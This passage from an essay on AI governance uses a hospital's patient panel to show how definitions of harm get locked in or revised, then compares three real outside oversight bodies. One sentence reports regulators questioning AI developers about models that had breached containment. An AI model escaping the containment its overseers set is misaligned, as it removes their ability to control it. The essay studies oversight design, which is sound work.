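Suppose that when the hospital adopts its guarantee, 30 per cent of patients think it harmful to give historians old psychiatric files. Over the next ten years, cheap software makes it easy to match old case notes to living families, and the figure rises to 70 per cent. The twelve named people may change their minds too, but nothing ensures that they will. If the hospital has trained a surrogate on their early votes, the surrogate will keep reproducing those judgments even if the twelve no longer agree with them.

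The named panel also shrinks. If each member has a 3 per cent chance each year of dying or leaving, fewer than seven will remain, on average, after eighteen years. $H_P$ equals 1 only if at least seven members vote "harmful", so once fewer than seven remain, no disclosure can count as harmful. Every possible assistant then meets the guarantee, including one that sends every file to every employer. The hospital could instead require a majority of the remaining members, but then the last member would eventually define harm alone.

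Property contracts deal with this problem by naming a role. If the buyer and seller can't agree on a valuer, or their valuer dies, the contract may let the president of a professional body appoint one. The hospital's yearly lot works similarly, and its results follow patients' opinion quite closely. If 30 per cent of patients object to releasing the file, a panel of twelve has a 4 per cent chance of calling the release harmful. The chance rises to 39 per cent if half of patients object, and to 88 per cent if 70 per cent do.

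Some changes in the verdict will be due to chance. When patients are evenly divided, two panels drawn in successive years disagree 47 per cent of the time, even if no patient has changed their mind. The hospital can reduce this by replacing only some of the members each year. If it replaces four of the twelve, and the other eight vote as they did before, the chance that the verdict flips falls to 25 per cent. However, the verdict will also respond more slowly when patients do change their minds.

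Letting the hospital's definition of harm follow opinion could protect patients better or worse. If patients have learned something about how easily people can identify old files, new panels will probably miss fewer harms than the old one did. But if patients have grown used to having no privacy and stopped caring about other people's, new panels would approve disclosures that the first panel would rightly have condemned. Keeping the original twelve members, with their views unchanged, would then protect patients better. Defining the panel by seats rather than names assumes that later panels will judge at least as well as the first. That seems reasonable for privacy, where most of what changes is knowledge about what strangers can do with data, but the hospital can't prove it.

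### Who chooses the people who choose?

Sceptics can reply that rotating the members only hides the lock-in. The hospital's directors select the panel, so its likely verdicts depend on their values. Somebody else appointed the directors, and somebody appointed those people in turn, but wherever this chain of appointments stops, it rests on a choice that no panel made.

A panel could try to escape by choosing its own successors. This turns the chain into a loop, but the founders' opinions can persist inside it. Call a member strict if he would condemn the release of the historian's file. Let $p$ be the share of strict people among those eligible, and $x_n$ the expected share on the panel after $n$ rounds of replacement. Suppose the outgoing panel gives weight $w$ to finding successors who resemble itself and weight $1-w$ to drawing people at random from the pool. Then $x_{n+1} = w\,x_n + (1-w)\,p$,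 and so:

$$x_n - p \ =\ w^n\,(x_0 - p)$$

If the founders were 80 per cent strict and the pool is 40 per cent strict, the panel starts 40 points away from the pool. With $w = 1$, the gap never closes and the founders' opinions are locked in. After ten rounds, the gap is still 14 points with $w = 0.9$, but less than a tenth of a point with $w = 0.5$.

The regress is therefore less damaging than it first appears. Somebody had to choose the first panel, but the influence of that choice fades if later rounds depend on it only partly. If the second panel is drawn by lot, $w = 0$ and the first panel has no influence on who sits on it.

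$p$ doesn't fade, because it depends on who is eligible. However many times the hospital redraws its panel from its own patients, the panel's opinion will keep returning to those patients' average, and the cousins who share a patient's genes will never be on the panel.

Political theorists call the difficulty of drawing this line the boundary problem, which Robert Goodin discusses in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A group can't decide its own membership by a vote, because somebody must first decide who gets to vote. One popular answer is to give a say to everybody whose interests a decision affects, but whom it affects depends on what is decided, which may depend on who decides. For example, if the hospital releases the psychiatric file, the daughter is the one affected, but if it refuses, she loses nothing and the historian loses a chapter.

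Goodin avoids the circle by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which he thinks could mean nearly everyone. For the hospital, that includes patients, relatives, researchers, insurers' customers and people not yet born who will inherit the diagnosis. The hospital could draw its twelve panelists from the whole country instead of its patient list. It can't draw any from future generations, so someone would have to represent those people, and the hospital would have to decide who appoints that representative.

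The boundary problem shows that the panel can't justify the boundary of its own pool. The hospital has to defend that boundary with its own reasons, much as it would have had to defend a written definition of harm. Some pools are still less arbitrary than others, and nearly everyone can see why a pool of insurance salesmen would be worse than a pool of patients.

### What a procedure can correct

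Even so, the hospital has fixed much less than it would have with a written rule. Under the rule against names, addresses and record numbers in messages, the message about the village and the rare diagnosis would pass until somebody rewrote the rule. A panel might also pass it at first, but if a neighbour identifies the patient and the patient complains, the panel can condemn the next such message without any change to the seven choices.

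The procedure fixes seven choices and leaves each verdict open to the next panel, whereas a written rule for 1,000 kinds of disclosure fixes all 1,000 verdicts. The procedure is also easier for outsiders to argue about. Few patients will read 1,000 verdicts, but they can form an opinion on whether twelve people drawn by lot should decide.

Deferring to a panel concentrates what is fixed in a few places, which can make the definition of harm easier to weaken. Somebody could change the panel's pool once, say from patients to staff, and affect every later verdict without mentioning any of them. To weaken a written rule, they would have to change it line by line, where anyone who read it could see the changes.

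The ability to correct mistakes also depends much more on some of the seven choices than on others. If the clerk's form has no space for complaints about earlier disclosures, the panel may never hear about the patient whom the neighbour identified, and it will make the same mistake every year. A bad form can therefore hinder correction more than a bad voting rule, which distorts verdicts on close cases. If the hospital can protect only one of the seven choices from interference, the information supplied to the panel looks like the best candidate.

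Deferring to a panel therefore reduces lock-in if the panel can repair the choices that remain fixed. Otherwise, lock-in mostly moves to those choices, so the rule for changes is the most important of the seven. It also matters whether that rule can itself change.

### Can the rule for changes change itself?

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought there was a logical obstacle. In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), he examined Article 88 of Denmark's constitution, which sets out how to amend the constitution. Suppose the authorities follow Article 88 exactly and use it to replace Article 88. At the hospital, the same steps would go as follows:

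1. Nine of the twelve panel members can change the panel's rules, and nobody else can.
2. Nine members vote for a new rule, that the hospital's ethics board can change the panel's rules and nobody else can.
3. Therefore the ethics board can change the panel's rules, and nobody else can.

The conclusion contradicts the first line, but the only reason to accept the conclusion is that the first line gave the nine members their power. Ross held that a valid argument can't work like this, because true premises must lead to a true conclusion, and here the premises and conclusion can't all be true.

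In a hospital with a verifier, this is as dangerous as the panel's opposite votes on Monday and Friday if the engineers enter both the old rule and the new one as premises. It might matter little in an ordinary hospital.

H. L. A. Hart had already suggested the natural solution in *Self-Referring Laws* (1964), which is that the old and new rules don't conflict because they apply to different times. Nine members have the power until the day of the vote, and the ethics board has it afterwards. This dates the panel's rules in the same way as its verdicts.

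Ross's solution was to assume a deeper rule behind Article 88. Roughly, people must obey the authority that Article 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. Nobody can amend this deeper rule, because it isn't part of the constitution and no authority in the chain has power over it. If Ross is right, people can use a procedure to change all its written rules, but an unwritten rule behind it stays fixed.

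Peter Suber disagreed in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). Legal systems do change their amendment clauses. In 1953, a Danish referendum held under the old rules approved a constitution that lowered the share of the electorate needed for future amendments from 45 to 40 per cent. Suber argues that such changes are valid because officials and citizens accept them, whether or not they can be logically derived from the old rules, so the law doesn't need an unamendable rule. He also invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules. Some of its opening rules are harder to change than others, but the players can change all of them.

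Suber's account is probably the better description of how law works. The hospital can't use it in a proof, because a verifier has no access to what people accept. It needs the succession of rules in writing. Let $r_n$ be the rules in force after the $n$th proposal for a change, and $r'$ the rules that the next proposal would bring in:

$$r_{n+1} = \begin{cases} r' & \text{if the proposal passes under } r_n \\ r_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

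This formula is close to Ross's deeper rule, written as software. Each $r_n$ can replace any part of itself, including the part about who can make changes, and no contradiction arises because each set of rules has its own number. But the formula is in the program that reads and applies the current rules, not in any $r_n$, and a vote under the rules can't alter that program. To alter it, somebody has to install new software, and the old proof doesn't cover what the new software will do.

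So a formal guarantee needs a part that the panel cannot amend from within, even if the law doesn't. That part can be as small as the rule "Apply whatever rules the last valid vote produced", which contains no view about privacy, patients or harm.

A more serious problem is that a panel with power over its own rules can give that power away. Nine members who are proud of their work might vote that nobody may ever change the rules again. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of such a vote in any year. The chance that it has happened within fifty years is:

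$$1 - 0.99^{50} \ \approx\ 0.39$$

No later panel could reverse the change, either. The hospital could forbid it with a clause saying that no vote can remove the power to make further changes. That clause would itself have to be unamendable, or nine members could delete it first and then freeze the rest. MacAskill preferred removing the risk of lock-in to locking in good values. The hospital can come close to removing that risk, but only by locking in one rule against lock-in. That seems worthwhile, because the clause blocks very few things that a later panel would have good reason to do.

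### When the hospital needs a new proof

Changing the written rules is not enough if the assistant still relies on a proof about the old panel. Every proof about a panel has the form "if the panel has property $A$, the guarantee holds". After a change, the hospital can keep the proof if the new panel also has property $A$. Otherwise it has to redo the proof or switch the assistant off.

The gate releases only drafts that the panel has passed, and the theorem about it holds for every possible panel. The theorem therefore still holds if the members, the pool they are drawn from, or the question they are asked changes. The proof doesn't lock in any values, but because it applies to every panel, we can infer little from it about outcomes.

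A proof that uses axioms about the panel guarantees more but leaves the panel less free. If the hospital has assumed that the panel never objects to sending a test result to the doctor who ordered it, a new panel can still adopt any policy on historians, but the proof no longer holds once the panel objects to sending a result to even one doctor who ordered it.

The surrogate is at the other end of the range. A proof about it establishes more about outcomes, but the surrogate reflects the opinions of the people who voted on its training cases, the question they answered and the form they read. If patients' views on psychiatric files move from 30 to 70 per cent, the surrogate stays at 30. The proof is still correct, but the hospital's new panel has no influence on what the assistant does.

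The hospital can limit the damage by measuring how far the new panel has moved. Let $u$ be the chance that, on a given request, the assistant makes a disclosure that the old panel would have passed and the new one would condemn. If $d$ limits the chance of a disclosure that the old panel would condemn, then:

$$\Pr(\text{the new panel would condemn the disclosure}) \ \le\ d + u$$

Suppose each new panel judges 300 responses from the past year, drawn at random from those the old panel would have passed. If it finds several harmful, the hospital knows that the surrogate is out of date and can retrain it. If it finds none, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident only that $u$ is below 0.01, ten times the $d$ of 0.001 that it started with, so the test can't extend the old guarantee at full strength. To bring the limit on $u$ down to 0.001 as well, the panel has to judge 3,000 responses, as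 many as a new certificate would need.

A new panel could do those 50 hours of work in its first two weeks, so drawing a new panel by lot each year works well enough with a yearly certificate. It works badly for patients in hiding, who most need protection. The hospital needs three million calls for a separate limit for these patients, which would take about four years at 2,000 calls a day. By then the hospital would have replaced the panel four times. Later panels could judge the stored calls about these patients again, but the oldest calls would be four years out of date, and callers may have learned new stories since.

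The time a new proof takes can produce lock-in. Suppose each change to the panel's rules takes the assistant out of service for six weeks while the engineers retrain the surrogate and run the verifier again. The panel can still change its rules, but the directors will press it to put up with a badly worded question rather than lose the assistant for that long, and the panel will put off small corrections until they add up to a large one. Over some years, the result could be much the same as if the rules couldn't be changed.

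The hospital can limit how often it needs a new proof by separating the parts of the proof. The gate's theorem can stay in force permanently, since no vote affects it. The surrogate's certificate should expire on the day the panel's term ends, so that nobody has to argue for a new one. If the panel makes its rule changes on the same day, the hospital needs only one new proof a year, however many changes there are. An urgent correction can go through the gate at once if it is a refusal, but has to wait if it is a permission.

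### Who can change three existing bodies?

Several organisations already consult outsiders about what AI systems or online platforms should be allowed to do. They differ in how much the outsiders can change their own role.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It was still active in October 2026, when its co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's conduct around elections (Oversight Board, 2026). Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other initial members jointly with them. Since then, the board has picked its own candidates, and trustees have formally appointed them. In the model of a panel that chooses its successors, this means a fairly high $w$. The board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) limit the effect by capping service at nine years and requiring members from seven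 regions of the world.

Amending the Oversight Board's charter requires a majority of the individual trustees, a majority of the board and Meta's agreement, so any of the three can block a change. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists six individual trustees, so four make a majority. Meta also selects the trustees.

The bylaws set out who can amend each article. Two thirds of the board's members can change the rules on members' terms of office, meetings and voting, but they need Meta's consent to change how the board reviews cases. After consulting the board, Meta can change the rules on how users submit cases. All these changes also need the consent of the individual managers of the company that runs the board, who are the same people as the individual trustees.

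Article 5 of the bylaws sets the rules for amending them, including Article 5 itself. The individual managers can amend it after consulting the board and Meta, so Ross's puzzle could arise here. They need Meta's consent for any change that would take away an authority Meta has. That clause gives the board no matching veto, but the charter gives it some protection, because the bylaws can't contradict the charter and nobody can amend the charter without a majority of the board.

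Meta also has a power over the Oversight Board that no amendment clause mentions: it can let the board run out of money without changing the board's rules. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair Carozza announced that Meta had secured the board's operations through 2028 by paying into an irrevocable trust. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports, from unnamed sources, that Meta has told members it may stop funding the board after that.

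The European Union's scientific panel advises on how to enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, for two-year terms. The Commission controls most of the choices that the hospital's directors control. It set the number at 60 in its call for applicants (European Commission, 2025), after consulting a board of the member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*, it assigns experts to tasks in consultation with the panel's chair. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least 80 per cent of the experts come from the EU and its close partners in Europe, although the models they assess are used worldwide,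 which is the kind of problem Goodin describes.

The panel has more freedom over its procedure. It adopts its own rules, including those on voting, by a simple majority, but the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) requires the panel's Secretariat to propose them first and then agree to them. The panel must review these rules at least every two years, which makes them less likely to stay fixed through neglect. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) also lets a majority of the panel's members formally warn the Commission's AI Office about a systemic risk without first being asked.

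So far the panel has had influence mainly by helping to ask questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in autumn 2026 the experts contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. At the meeting on 23 November, the Commission also invited the experts to suggest topics for their future work.

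OpenAI's public input gives outsiders the least control. In August 2025 the company published the results of a survey in which more than 1,000 people from several countries judged possible responses from its models. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested and rejected or postponed others. It chose the participants and the questions and decided what to do with the answers, and the participants had no rules of their own to amend.

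| | Oversight Board | EU scientific panel | OpenAI's public input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the people | The board proposes, and trustees whom Meta selected appoint | The Commission | OpenAI |
| Effect of a verdict | Binds Meta on the post in question | Advises the AI Office | Informs OpenAI |
| Who can change the basic rules | Trustees, Meta and the board together | EU institutions | OpenAI |
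| What the outsiders can change themselves | Most rules on their terms and voting, if the managers consent | Their procedure, if the Secretariat agrees | Nothing |

In each case, the organisation that the outsiders are meant to guide, or the authority that appointed them, keeps control of some of the most important choices. This isn't always a fault, since the Commission answers to elected bodies (the hospital's directors may not) and a panel with full control of its own rules could entrench itself. But if the hospital copied any of these arrangements, patients who wanted to know whose values its guarantee protects would also have to look at whoever selects the twelve members and writes their question.

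No publicly known formal safety guarantee relies on any of the three. The Oversight Board would be the easiest to connect to one, because its verdicts on individual posts are binding. Meta could try to prove that its software carries out each verdict within the seven days the bylaws allow. The proof would need an exception for verdicts that would break the law, which a court or a lawyer would have to identify. It would also cover only the post the board had reviewed. Meta looks for identical posts in a similar context and decides whether it has the capacity to act on them, so most of what users see would depend on a judgment the board never made.
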